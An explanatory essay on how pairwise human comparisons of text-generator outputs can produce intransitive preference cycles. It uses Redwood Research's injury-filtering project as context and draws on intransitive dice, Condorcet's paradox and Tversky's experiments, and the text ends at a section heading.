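# Intransitive preferences when people compare model outputs, and what they mean for judging filtered policies

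## Filtered generators, pairwise comparisons and win rates

People who build text generators often judge them by pairwise comparison. A rater reads a prompt and two outputs, one from each of two systems, and picks the better output. After hundreds or thousands of comparisons, the system that wins more than half the time counts as the better one. The method is simple and needs no agreed scale of quality, but it can produce a cycle in which system A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Such preferences are called intransitive, and they don't establish which of the three systems is best.

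The problem arose in practice in 2021, when Redwood Research, an AI alignment group (alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend), was trying to stop a story-writing model from ever describing an injury, without making its stories worse. About seven weeks into the work, Shlegeris (2021) remarked in passing in *Redwood Research’s current project* that the team's standard for "not worse" had awkward mathematical properties, though he thought they would do no harm in this case.

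### A story generator with a filter

The model received three sentences of a fan fiction story and added a fourth, which was not supposed to injure anyone. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, the project's paper, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) defined a failure for the labellers as a sentence that introduces a new injury to a living person or animal, or reveals that an injury already in the prompt is worse than a reader would have expected. The injury has to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death count. According to Shlegeris, damage to skeletons and robots does not count, and the labellers had to ask about vampires.

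Injury in fan fiction stood in for a catastrophic act by a future AI system. Even one such act would be too many, so the aim was to eliminate injuries rather than just make them rare.

The team used a classifier, a second language model that takes a prompt and a candidate sentence and scores how likely the sentence is to be injurious. They trained it on many thousands of examples labelled by contractors. The filter refuses any sentence that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it refuse more harmful sentences, but also more harmless ones.

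The system draws a sentence from the generator and scores it. If the score is too high, the system discards the sentence and draws again until one scores low enough to output. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, told Filan (2022), in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the generator itself stays unchanged.

Suppose that for some prompt the generator writes "She sat down" half the time, "He laughed" 30% of the time and "He fell and broke his wrist" 20% of the time. The filter refuses the broken wrist. The other two sentences now share all the probability between them in their old proportion of five to three, so "She sat down" appears 62.5% of the time and "He laughed" 37.5%. In general, if the filter accepts a share a(x) of the generator's outputs for prompt x, then

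filtered probability of y = (unfiltered probability of y) / a(x) for every accepted sentence y, and 0 for every refused one.

The system needs 1/a(x) draws on average, which is 1.25 here. Some prompts need many more. For example, a story in the middle of a sword fight has few harmless continuations. Ziegler and colleagues therefore stopped after 100 draws and output nothing if none had passed. This limit almost never matters when the filter accepts half of all sentences, but if it accepts only one in a hundred, the system outputs nothing about 37% of the time.

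A *policy* is a text generator treated as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The generator alone is the *unfiltered policy*, and the generator with the classifier and redrawing is the *filtered policy*. Both use the same model, but they are different policies because they assign different probabilities to the same outputs. The *rejection rate*, r, is the share of the unfiltered policy's outputs that the filter rejects, averaged over prompts.

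### Why the team judged quality by comparison

Ziegler told Filan that a quality measure was needed because, without one, a classifier that always answered "unsafe" would pass every test, even though a filter that refuses everything is useless. He also tied the measure to the alignment tax, which is the performance a system loses when developers make it safe. If the tax is high, developers have a strong incentive to cut corners on safety.

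Ziegler thought a direct measure of the filtered text was better motivated than the false positive rate, the share of harmless sentences that the filter refuses, and he seems right. Refusing a harmless sentence does the reader no harm if the next draw is just as good. It does harm when the refused sentences were better, for instance because the scene called for a wound and the sentences that remain ignore the fight. A reader can distinguish these cases by looking at the sentence that finally appears, but not from a count of refusals.

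Ziegler and colleagues asked readers which of two sentences was better instead of having them score each one out of ten. Earlier work on human preferences had found absolute scores hard to calibrate across raters, since one person might give a seven where another gives a five. Comparisons avoid much of this problem because a harsh rater is harsh on both sentences. They compared the filtered policy with the unfiltered one because they wanted to know what the filter took away from the original policy.

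Shlegeris set out the direct procedure. Each comparison starts with a random prompt. The generator produces one completion as the unfiltered entry, then produces more until the classifier accepts one, which becomes the filtered entry. A person sees the prompt with both completions and chooses the better one. After many comparisons, the result is the share that the filtered completion wins.

This share is an estimate of the *win rate*. For any two policies X and Y, W(X, Y) is the chance that a rater prefers a random output of X to a random output of Y on the same prompt, where a tie counts as half a win:

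W(X, Y) = P(rater prefers X's output) + ½ · P(rater calls it a tie).

The probabilities are over the prompt, both outputs and the rater's verdict. If raters prefer X in 90 of 200 comparisons, prefer Y in 80 and call 30 ties, the estimate of W(X, Y) is (90 + 15)/200, or 52.5%. Counting each tie as half a win makes W(X, Y) and W(Y, X) add up to one, so the estimate of W(Y, X) is 47.5%. It also gives any policy a win rate of exactly one half against itself, so one half represents "no difference".

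W is an average over prompts, so it depends on which prompts are used, a choice Shlegeris found confusing. Fewer than 1% of randomly chosen fan fiction excerpts were at all likely to continue in an injurious way, so on random excerpts the test mostly measures whether the filtered policy keeps up on easy prompts. Excerpts whose original continuations included an injury would make a much harder test. A reader commented that on prompts that lead straight to violence, any harmless continuation would look unrealistic and lose. The reply conceded this for those prompts, but they are rare and the team defined quality over the whole distribution, so the average would hardly move. A filtered policy can therefore have a good win rate and still write poorly in the scenes the team built the filter for.

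The length of the output matters too. Raters saw one added sentence, and Ziegler told Filan that this was perhaps "easy mode" compared with a whole story. He expected the filtered text to become rather boring over many sentences.

### Cycles and the Bradley-Terry model

Say that X *beats* Y when W(X, Y) is above one half. A relation is *transitive* if A over B and B over C always imply A over C. "Taller than" is transitive, and so is "has a higher average mark than". "Beats" need not be. A *cycle* is a set of three or more policies each of which beats the next, with the last beating the first, for example

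W(A, B) = W(B, C) = W(C, A) = 0.6.

The definition of W allows these numbers because it defines each win rate for a single pair of policies and doesn't constrain how the three win rates relate.

Many people who work with comparisons do tie them together, by fitting a model. The usual choice is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s. Chess ratings rest on a rescaled version of it. The model gives each policy X a single score s(X) and derives every win rate from the difference of two scores:

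W(X, Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(Y) − s(X))).

Equal scores give one half, and the win rate climbs towards one as X's lead grows. With scores of 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, the formula gives

W(A, B) = W(B, C) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) ≈ 0.62
W(A, C) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.73.

The last figure needs no direct comparison of A with C. Much of the model's appeal is that a few comparisons yield predictions for every pair. But the model assumes that A beats B exactly when A has the higher score, so it cannot represent a cycle, in which each policy would need a higher score than the next. If each pair in the 0.6 example were compared equally often, the model would give A, B and C the same score and predict a win rate of one half for every pair. An analyst who looked only at the fitted scores would wrongly conclude that raters could not tell the three policies apart.

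Ziegler and colleagues noted that some researchers use comparisons to fit a numerical quality function. They chose the simplest option and reported the win rate itself, which was within a percentage point of one half. Using the win rate directly does not require assuming that quality lies on a single scale.

### The remark and the question about dice

Shlegeris first described the goal as having people judge the filtered completion better at least about half the time. There was no reason to expect a higher rate, since a filter for injuries only removes sentences and has no particular tendency to pick good ones. He called this the "better almost 50% of the time" property and presented it as one way to make "we don't want the filtered policy to be worse" measurable. He added that the property was "actually kind of badly behaved", but it seemed fine to him for this project because the team would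 always be comparing against one fixed unfiltered distribution.

A reader of the post had looked up intransitive dice, sets of dice in which each die beats the next more often than not and the last beats the first, and could not see what the dice were in this case. The reply was that the dice are policies. Take three text generators, and call X better than Y when a person who sees a sample from each prefers X's more than half the time; that notion of "better" is intransitive. (As posted, the reply has the person preferring the sample from "the latter", which would be Y's. The sense needs "the former". The slip leaves the argument intact, since a circle is still a circle when read in the other direction.)

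Let Y be the standard policy, and let X and Z be two cautious ones. The reader then suggested that intransitivity may not be a problem, because the team compares X with Y and Z with Y, and does not really care how X would do against Z.

That is the natural reading of the parenthesis, and on that reading the reassurance depends on comparing every filtered policy with the same opponent, Y. Each policy then gets a single win rate, and win rates can always be ranked. But the ranking describes only how the policies fare against Y. Whether that is enough depends on what the team wants to know, and a team with a filter may want to know at least three different things.

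One question is whether the filter lowers quality. This involves only two policies, the filtered and the unfiltered, and a preference cycle needs at least three, so a single win rate addresses it. Shlegeris had this question in mind.

Another question is which of several filters is best. Ziegler and colleagues trained four classifiers in succession, each time adding data from one more kind of attack, and compared all four with the same unfiltered generator. Changing a classifier's threshold also produces a new filter. Someone choosing between two of these filters does care how X would do against Z, so the reader's "don't really care" no longer applies.

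A team that improves its filter step by step may compare each version only with the one before. It then has no direct evidence that the tenth version is as good as the first. The plan in Shlegeris could have led to a short chain of this kind. Running a generator and a classifier repeatedly takes a lot of compute, so once the filter worked, the team meant to train a single generator to behave like the filtered policy without redrawing samples. Suppose raters found this new generator about as good as the filtered policy, and the filtered policy about as good as the unfiltered one. Those win rates would not establish that the new generator was about as good as the unfiltered policy. Under Shlegeris's rule of always comparing with the unfiltered distribution, the team would have to compare the two directly.

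## How "better more than half the time" can run in a circle

A set of dice with only three numbers each shows how policies can play the part of dice. Hązła, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections*, give it as a simple and well-known example:

A = {2, 4, 9}, B = {1, 6, 8}, C = {3, 5, 7}.

Two players each roll a different die, and the higher number wins. Each die has three equally likely numbers (an ordinary cube can carry each one on two faces), so every pair of dice has nine equally likely outcomes. Each number from 1 to 9 appears on only one die, so ties are impossible. The tables show the winner of each outcome.

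| A against B | B rolls 1 | B rolls 6 | B rolls 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rolls 2 | A | B | B |
| A rolls 4 | A | B | B |
| A rolls 9 | A | A | A |

| B against C | C rolls 3 | C rolls 5 | C rolls 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B rolls 1 | C | C | C |
| B rolls 6 | B | B | C |
| B rolls 8 | B | B | B |

| C against A | A rolls 2 | A rolls 4 | A rolls 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C rolls 3 | C | A | A |
| C rolls 5 | C | C | A |
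| C rolls 7 | C | C | A |

Die A beats die B in five of the nine outcomes, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. The probability of winning is therefore 5/9, or about 55.6%, in each matchup.

### Three filters on one generator

Dice translate into filtered policies exactly. Suppose that for some prompt a generator has nine possible outputs, each with probability 1/9, and that one rater ranks them from 1 (worst) to 9 (best) and always prefers the higher-ranked of any two. Filter A accepts only the outputs ranked 2, 4 and 9, filter B only 1, 6 and 8, and filter C only 3, 5 and 7. Each filter accepts a third of what the generator writes, so each accepted output ends up with probability (1/9)/(1/3) = 1/3, the same as a number on a three-number die. The tables above now describe the rater's verdicts, and

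W(A, B) = W(B, C) = W(C, A) = 5/9.

The three filtered policies form a cycle, although the rater never contradicts himself. He could always rank three outputs, one from each policy. There are 27 such trios, all equally likely. In 18 of them, two of the statements "A's output is better than B's", "B's is better than C's" and "C's is better than A's" are true, and in the other nine only one is. All three are never true together, so no single trio contains a cycle. But each statement is true in a different set of 15 trios, which is a majority, so comparing the policies two at a time produces a cycle.

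This differs from a cycle that comes from disagreement between raters, since here there is only one rater and he has a complete ranking.

### Why a consistent rater is not enough

A win rate counts wins and ignores their size. If we treat the ranks as measures of quality, C's five wins over A are by 1, 3, 1, 5 and 3 points, an average of 2.6. A's four wins are by 1, 6, 4 and 2 points, an average of 3.25, and the three largest come from its single excellent output. C never produces the best output, but most of the time it produces something slightly better than A's two weaker outputs. The winning margins total 13 points for each, but C has one more win.

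Replacing the 9 with 1,000 would not change any cell in the tables. As Rooney (2025) notes in *Winning Probabilities of Balanced and Nontransitive n-tuples of Dice*, only the relative order of the numbers affects who wins. Once a policy's best output beats everything the rival can write, improving that output further does not raise the policy's win rate.

Average quality behaves differently. Let q(y) be a number that measures the quality of output y, and let Q(X) be the average of q over the outputs of policy X. The average margin by which X exceeds Y is then Q(X) − Q(Y), and around any circle these margins cancel:

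[Q(A) − Q(B)] + [Q(B) − Q(C)] + [Q(C) − Q(A)] = 0.

The three average margins around a cycle sum to zero, so they cannot all be positive, and average quality cannot cycle. To compute a win rate, we replace each margin with a one or a zero before averaging, so the three results no longer have to cancel.

Using the average requires someone to supply the numbers q(y), because a ranking does not determine them. The table below gives the nine outputs' scores on four scales, each of which orders every pair of outputs as the rater does.

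| Scale | Average of A | Average of B | Average of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks 1 to 9 as they stand | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Best output raised from 9 to 12 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Outputs 6 to 9 each raised by 10 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 8.3 |
| Outputs 1 and 2 each lowered by 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The three policies have the same average if each output's score is its rank. A is best if brilliant outputs count for a lot, B is best if the priority is clearing a standard between outputs 5 and 6, and C is best if the priority is avoiding very bad outputs. Any of these could be a sensible view of quality, and a team cannot learn from pairwise verdicts alone which one its rater holds. A team that wants averages therefore has to deal with the calibration problem that pairwise comparison was meant to avoid.

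Equal averages don't rule out a cycle either, as the first row shows. *Local fluctuations, majorization, and nontransitivity in cube tilings of ℤᵈ* (2026) uses a geometric construction to produce another example, in which three random scores with the same average, 81/16, beat each other in a circle with probabilities 132/256, 131/256 and 129/256. Nor does a cycle require policies that differ in consistency, such as a steady C and an erratic A. *Nontransitivity in Trybula triplets* (Yakusheva, 2026) studies a family of three-way cycles in which all three scores have the same average and the same variance.

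### Filters that differ only in their threshold

The three filters above accept completely different outputs. A real team is more likely to compare several thresholds of one classifier, where every output that passes a strict threshold also passes a looser one. Preferences can still form a cycle despite this overlap.

Suppose we keep the nine outputs but change how often the generator writes them. Among these nine, the outputs in A now make up one sixth of the total, those in B one third and those in C one half, with equal shares inside each group. The generator also writes some outputs that contain injuries, which every threshold rejects. The classifier gives A the lowest risk scores, B middling scores and C somewhat higher ones. A strict threshold then accepts only A, a medium threshold accepts A and B, and a loose threshold accepts all nine.

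The strict policy beats the medium one. A third of the medium policy's outputs come from A, against which the strict policy scores one half, and two thirds come from B, against which it scores 5/9:

W(strict, medium) = ⅓ · ½ + ⅔ · 5/9 ≈ 0.537.

The same kind of sum gives W(medium, loose) ≈ 0.509 and W(loose, strict) ≈ 0.509. When the threshold is loosened from strict to medium and then from medium to loose, the rater prefers the text from the stricter threshold more than half the time at each step. Yet when the rater compares strict and loose directly, they prefer the loose text more than half the time.

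The example depends on a particular arrangement of qualities and risk scores, and two of its pairwise win rates are barely above one half. It shows that a cycle is possible with a single classifier, but gives no reason to expect one.

### How strong a cycle can be

Three policies cannot form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. In any single trio of outputs, at most two of those three wins can occur, so the three win rates add up to at most two and the lowest is at most 2/3. The limit is lower still if the outputs are drawn independently, meaning that one policy's output gives no information about another's. For a given prompt, this holds if the team samples each completion separately.

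Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła described cycles of independent random variables in 1959, in a short note that did not mention dice. Trybuła (1961), in *On the paradox of three random variables*, then worked out exactly which cycles are possible. Write x, y and z for the three win rates around the circle, all above one half, with x the smallest. In the version that Vuksanovic and Hildebrand (2020) use in *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities*, three independent draws can produce these win rates if and only if

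x + yz ≤ 1.

Both y and z are at least x, so x + x² ≤ 1, which means x is at most (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The dice above satisfy the condition because 5/9 + 25/81 is about 0.86. The cycle used earlier to define the term, with three win rates of 0.6, also satisfies it because 0.6 + 0.36 = 0.96, and Rooney gives three dice that produce these win rates.

The condition excludes most sets of three probabilities that would form a cycle. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand calculated that if someone picks three numbers between 0 and 1 at random, about 1.1% of the picks are cycles that independent draws can produce. All three numbers are above one half in 12.5% of picks, so independent draws can produce only about 9% of those.

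Three filters on one generator can reach the limit. Suppose the generator has five outputs, ranked from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with probabilities of 12.7%, 20.6%, 33.3%, 20.6% and 12.7%. Filter A accepts outputs 1 and 4, filter B accepts only output 3, and filter C accepts outputs 2 and 5. After filtering, A produces output 4 with probability 0.618 and output 1 otherwise, while C produces output 2 with probability 0.618 and output 5 otherwise. So A beats B 61.8% of the time, and B beats C equally often. C loses to A only if C produces output 2 and A produces output 4, which has probability 0.618 × 0.618 ≈ 0.382, so C beats A 61.8% of the time too. B always produces the middle output, A usually produces a slightly better one but sometimes the worst, and C usually produces a slightly worse one but sometimes the best.

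Longer cycles can have stronger links. For n policies, the highest value that every link can reach together is

1 − 1 / (4 cos²(π/(n + 2))).

| Policies in the cycle | Highest possible value of the weakest link |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.618 |
| 4 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.692 |
| 6 | 0.707 |
| 10 | 0.732 |
| No limit on the number | approaches 0.750 |

The formula correctly gives one half for n = 2, since two policies cannot both beat each other. According to Rooney, the bound was implicit in Trybuła's *On the paradox of n random variables* (1965); Bogdanov published the closed formula in Russian in 2010, and Komisarski confirmed it with a geometric argument in 2021. Rooney showed that for every fraction between one half and the limit, there is a cycle of fair dice in which each die beats the next with that probability.

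Four is the only number of dice for which the limit is a fraction, so only sets of four fair dice can reach it. The best-known intransitive dice, devised by the statistician Bradley Efron in the 1960s, reach this limit. Martin Gardner popularized them in his *Scientific American* column in 1970.

Die A has a 4 on four faces and a 0 on the other two. Die B has a 3 on every face. Die C has a 2 on four faces and a 6 on the other two. Die D has a 5 on three faces and a 1 on the other three.

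A beats B whenever A rolls a 4, which happens two thirds of the time. B beats C whenever C rolls a 2, also two thirds of the time. C always beats D when C rolls a 6, and beats it half the time when C rolls a 2, so C wins 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 of the time. D always beats A when D rolls a 5, and beats it a third of the time when D rolls a 1, so D wins 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 of the time. The average rolls are about 2.7 for A, 3 for B, 3.3 for C and 3 for D, so when A beats B and B beats C, the loser has the higher average each time.

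The bound also explains why the first example needed three outputs per filter. With two equally likely outputs each and no ties, win rates come in quarters, so a policy that beats another must win at least 75% of the time. No cycle of any length can have every win rate that high. Coelho, Franco and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Central Limit Theorem for intransitive dice* that, for fair dice without repeated numbers, a cycle needs at least three faces per die, and that three or more faces allow a cycle of any length.

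These limits apply to one consistent rater and one prompt. When consistent raters disagree with each other, three policies can form a cycle in which each beats the next in 2/3 of comparisons.

### How often random dice form a cycle

Efron chose his numbers to make a cycle. In *Intransitive Dice*, Conrey, Gabbard and colleagues (2013) used a computer to study how common cycles are among dice that weren't chosen to produce them. They began with the 32 six-sided dice that use only the numbers 1 to 6 and add up to 21, like an ordinary die. In 4,417 ordered triples, A beat B and B beat C. Among these, A beat C 1,756 times, C beat A 1,731 times, and they tied 930 times, so the first two results were almost no help in predicting the third.

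They then increased the number of faces n, still using numbers from 1 to n and fixing the total at n(n + 1)/2. In samples of 10,000 triples, the share that formed cycles rose from 19.3% with 10 faces to 22.7% with 20 and 24.5% with 50, while ties became rare. They conjectured that the share approaches one quarter as n grows.

In *The probability that a random triple of dice is transitive* (2022), Polymath, an open online collaboration of mathematicians, proved this for a closely related way of drawing the dice. Each die is a random sequence of n numbers with the required total, so sets of faces that can be ordered in more ways come up more often. In *The intransitive dice kernel* (2023), Sah and Sawhney proved the original conjecture, in which every distinct set of faces is equally likely. They also showed that the chance of a tie between two dice shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

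Hązła and colleagues point out that one quarter is the largest possible share of cycles among triples, and a counting argument like Polymath's shows why. A die is the middle of a triple if one of the other two beats it and it beats the remaining one. All three dice are middles in a cycle, but only one is in a triple with a clear order. If c is the share of cycles, the average number of middles per triple is 3c + (1 − c), or 1 + 2c. A die is the middle most often when it beats exactly half of the others. If every die in a large collection does so, the average number of middles is 1.5, so c is one quarter. Most of Polymath's proof is devoted to showing that almost every die with the fixed total beats about half of the rest.

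The result depends heavily on how one draws the dice. Conrey and colleagues tried several other rules:

| Rule for drawing the dice | Faces | Cycles found |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 1 to n, fixed total | 50 | 24.5% of 10,000 triples |
| Random real numbers, rescaled to the same total | 30 | 151 of 870 triples without ties |
| Whole numbers of any size, fixed total | 20 | 13 of 1,000 triples |
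| Numbers from 1 to n, any total | 50 | 3 of 1,000 triples |

The last row is the simplest to explain. Without a fixed total, some dice have higher numbers overall. With many faces, the die with the higher total almost always beats the other, and a ranking by total cannot contain a cycle. Hązła and colleagues report that even a small variation in the totals is enough to eliminate cycles. For numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1, this happens once the totals may differ from zero by much more than the logarithm of the number of faces. With a million faces, that logarithm is about 14, while the totals of unconstrained dice have a standard deviation of about 577.

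A fixed total is not enough to make cycles common. Hązła and colleagues proved that if the faces come from almost any uneven continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, the share of cycles tends to zero even though all the totals are equal. The die whose faces have the higher average percentile usually wins, where a face's percentile is the share of the common distribution that lies below it. With a bell curve, two dice can have the same total but different average percentiles, which puts them in order. When numbers are evenly spread, a fixed total also fixes the average percentile, so it can no longer order the dice.

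Cycles are common among random dice only when the dice have almost exactly the same average rank. The three filters in the example do, since each one's ranks add up to 15, but filters that divide a generator's outputs at random would not. Coelho and colleagues studied the corresponding case, in which three dice split the numbers 1 to 3n between them, with n numbers on each. They proved that the share of splits that produce a cycle tends to zero as n grows. This share falls more slowly than exponentially, but nobody has established the exact rate.

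Conrey and colleagues conjectured that every pattern of wins and losses becomes equally likely for any number of dice, which would give four dice a clear order 37.5% of the time. *Intransitive dice tournament is not quasirandom* (Cornacchia and Hązła, 2020) disproved this for dice with evenly spread real numbers and a fixed total, and Sah and Sawhney later disproved it for the original dice. A clear order is slightly more common than conjectured, at about 39% in Polymath's experiments, because two dice with similar faces tend to beat the same opponents, so their results against a third and fourth die are not quite independent.

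Cycles can be common even when each win rate is close to one half. For the n-sided dice that Cornacchia and Hązła studied, the typical win rate differs from one half by order 1/n. If the gap were exactly 1/n and each policy had 1,000 equally likely outputs, the win rate would be 50.1%, and a team would need about 250,000 comparisons to bring the standard error down to the size of the gap. The win rates of 2/3 for Efron's dice and 5/9 for the three filters are much further from one half than is typical.

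It is uncertain how much of this applies to real filters, because a classifier does not pick outputs at random and a generator's outputs are not equally likely. The condition of near-equal average rank still helps in judging when cycles are likely. A team comparing filters of clearly different quality has little reason to expect a cycle from independent draws alone. Filters that all leave quality almost unchanged, as Redwood Research intended, are closer to the case where cycles are common, but the differences that make up the cycle are also likely to be very small.

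## Cycles that come from raters and prompts

The cycles among dice and filters came from chance in the outputs. Three policies can also form a cycle when each one always gives the same output to a given prompt. This can happen because raters disagree, because different prompts favour different policies, or because a single rater weighs several qualities in a way that doesn't produce a consistent ranking.

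### Raters who disagree

Suppose there is one prompt, and policies A, B and C each have one fixed output for it. Three raters rank the outputs:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Clara | C | A | B |

Anna and Clara prefer A to B, Anna and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Clara prefer C to A. If a random one of the three judges each comparison, then

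W(A, B) = W(B, C) = W(C, A) = 2/3.

This is Condorcet's paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in a 1785 essay on majority decisions. All three raters are consistent and would give the same answers tomorrow. The cycle appears only when someone counts majorities, because different people make up each majority.

The groups don't have to be equal to produce a cycle. Ben's order is the only one that puts B above A, so W(A, B) is one minus the share of raters who think like Ben. W(B, C) is one minus Clara's share, and W(C, A) is one minus Anna's. If everyone holds one of these three orders, there is a cycle exactly when each group makes up less than half of the raters. With shares of 45% for Anna's order, 30% for Ben's and 25% for Clara's, the win rates are 70%, 75% and 55%. If Anna's group grows to 55%, W(C, A) falls to 45% and A beats both rivals. A team can therefore create or remove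 a cycle by hiring different raters, without changing any policy.

### Prompts in place of raters

The same table works with prompts instead of people. Suppose one rater judges three filtered policies on three kinds of story:

| Story so far | Best sentence | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sword fight | A | B | C |
| A sickbed | B | C | A |
| A quarrel at dinner | C | A | B |

If each kind of story makes up a third of the prompts, each policy again beats the next in 2/3 of comparisons. The rater has a clear favourite on every prompt, but averaging over the prompts produces a cycle with no overall favourite.

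The choice of prompts can hide such a cycle as well as produce it. Suppose that 1% of prompts are likely to lead to an injury, and that three filters form this perfect cycle on those prompts but are evenly matched on the other 99%. Each win rate around the cycle is then 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.667, or about 50.2%. If the test used only the prompts likely to lead to an injury, each win rate would be 66.7%.

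All three comparisons also need to use the same mix of prompts. If a team compared A with B on sword fights, B with C on sickbeds and C with A on quarrels, each policy would beat the next every time, even if 90% of real prompts were sword fights, where A is clearly the best. The test design causes this cycle, and even average quality scores could form one if each comparison used different prompts.

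### Why these cycles can be stronger

When one rater compares independently drawn outputs from three policies on one prompt, the three win rates in a cycle cannot all exceed 0.618. Pooling raters or prompts can raise all three to 2/3, because the choice of rater or prompt fixes the ranking of all three outputs at once.

The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each contain two of the links "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". The other three rankings, ACB, CBA and BAC, each contain only one. All three links can reach 2/3 only if every ranking contains two of them. The rankings from Anna, Ben and Clara meet this condition. For example, whenever A comes last, B comes first and C is in the middle.

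Independent draws can't be coordinated like that. A bad output from A may be drawn with any output from B and any output from C, so some trios land in one of the three unhelpful orders, as nine of the 27 did in the first dice example. Even at the limit of 0.618, the three win rates add up to only about 1.85, so about 15% of trios contain just one link.

The difference grows as cycles get longer. Four raters with the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC give each link a majority of three to one, and ten raters ranking ten policies can give each link a majority of nine to one. Independent draws cannot bring every link to 75%, however long the cycle is.

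Most evaluations combine these sources of variation, since each comparison uses a random prompt, whichever rater is available and freshly drawn outputs. The ceiling for three policies is still 2/3, as long as every verdict comes from some ranking of the outputs and all three pairs use the same mix of raters and prompts.

### One rater weighing several qualities

A single rater can have cyclic preferences among three fixed outputs, even without any randomness. This can happen if the rater cares about grammar, vividness and fit with the plot, and prefers whichever output is better on at least two.

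| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | A | B | C |
| Vividness | B | C | A |
| Fit with the plot | C | A | B |

The rater prefers A to B for its grammar and fit, B to C for its grammar and vividness, and C to A for its vividness and fit. He will do so every time, so each link in the cycle has a win rate of 100%. The limit of 2/3 does not apply because he has no ranking of the three outputs.

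Kenneth May tested a choice of this kind in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954). His participants chose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, each weak on a different trait. According to *Pairwise preferences in the stable marriage problem* (2018), a significant portion of them expressed the same cycle. May argued that in many economic situations no utility scale can represent what people prefer, not even one that only ranks options.

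People who choose at random would produce cycles in both directions equally often, so a shared direction suggests something more than guessing, but it could still come from mistakes. Suppose most people rank the candidates A, B, C and sometimes slip. One slip, on A against C, produces the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The opposite cycle takes two slips, so it is rarer. May's participants made each comparison only once, so we can't tell a slip from a settled preference.

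Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles that the same person would repeat. The psychologist Amos Tversky began with a rule an employer might use. Intelligence matters most, but the scores are unreliable, so the employer ignores small differences in intelligence and decides those cases on experience. Say that a difference of one point is too small to count:

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
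|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

X and Y are too close in intelligence for the difference to count, so X wins on experience. Y beats Z for the same reason. But Z is two points more intelligent than X, which is enough to count, so Z beats X. This rule is called a lexicographic semiorder.

For his first experiment, Tversky designed five gambles that invited people to use the rule:

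| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, where a difference of 1/24 is easy to ignore. Tversky expected people to choose the higher prize when two gambles were neighbours, and the better chance of winning when they were far apart. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers.

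For six of the eight people, the majority choices formed a cycle in the predicted direction, and the result was statistically significant for five of them by Tversky's test. One of the six chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Another described the rule almost exactly when interviewed. When asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

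The pattern depended on how far apart the gambles were in probability and prize. Among 36 other undergraduates, 13 showed it in a short session with these gambles. Only six showed it when Tversky made the differences in probability larger, and eight when he made the differences in prizes smaller.

In the second experiment, 36 undergraduates compared applicants to a college, each described by percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. The instructions told them that intellectual ability mattered most. Tversky kept the 15 who followed the threshold rule in a first session and gave each of them five new profiles, spaced to suit the threshold that he or she seemed to use. Each person judged every pair three times. Adding up all 15 people's choices gives these totals, where e is the most intellectually able applicant and a the least:

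| Pair | Times the less able applicant won, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| a against b | 39 |
| b against c | 32 |
| c against d | 36 |
| d against e | 33 |
| a against e | 2 |

Overall, 30.7% of the triples were intransitive. Tversky estimated that the threshold rule would produce 30.2%, and that people whose majority choices were transitive would produce 19.9%. He selected his participants, so these figures don't show how common intransitive preferences are, and he did not claim that they did.

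Tversky also asked which ways of weighing qualities are safe. If a rater gives each output a total score on its own and then compares the totals, his preferences are transitive, because numbers are. He may instead compare the outputs one quality at a time and add up the advantages. Let uᵢ(x) be the value of output x on quality i, and let φᵢ be a function that turns a difference on that quality into an advantage. The rater prefers x to y when

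φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + φ₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) + … > 0.

Tversky proved that with three or more qualities, this rule is always transitive only if every φᵢ is a straight line, so that doubling a difference doubles the advantage. The rule then amounts to comparing total scores. With two qualities, the two functions must be the same up to a change of unit. Most people probably give small differences less than their proportional weight at times. A rater who does this with three or more qualities will have a cycle somewhere in his preferences, although he may never see the outputs that reveal it.

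He thought people were more likely to score options separately if they saw them one after the other, and to compare them quality by quality if the display encouraged it. Pairwise evaluation usually puts two completions side by side, which may well encourage raters to compare them quality by quality.

A team that improves a filter in small steps could get a cycle from the threshold rule. If each version is slightly less coherent but slightly more vivid than the last, a rater may overlook the loss of coherence each time and prefer the newer version. When he compares the fifth version with the first, the loss is large enough to notice and he prefers the first.

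### Whether people really choose in circles

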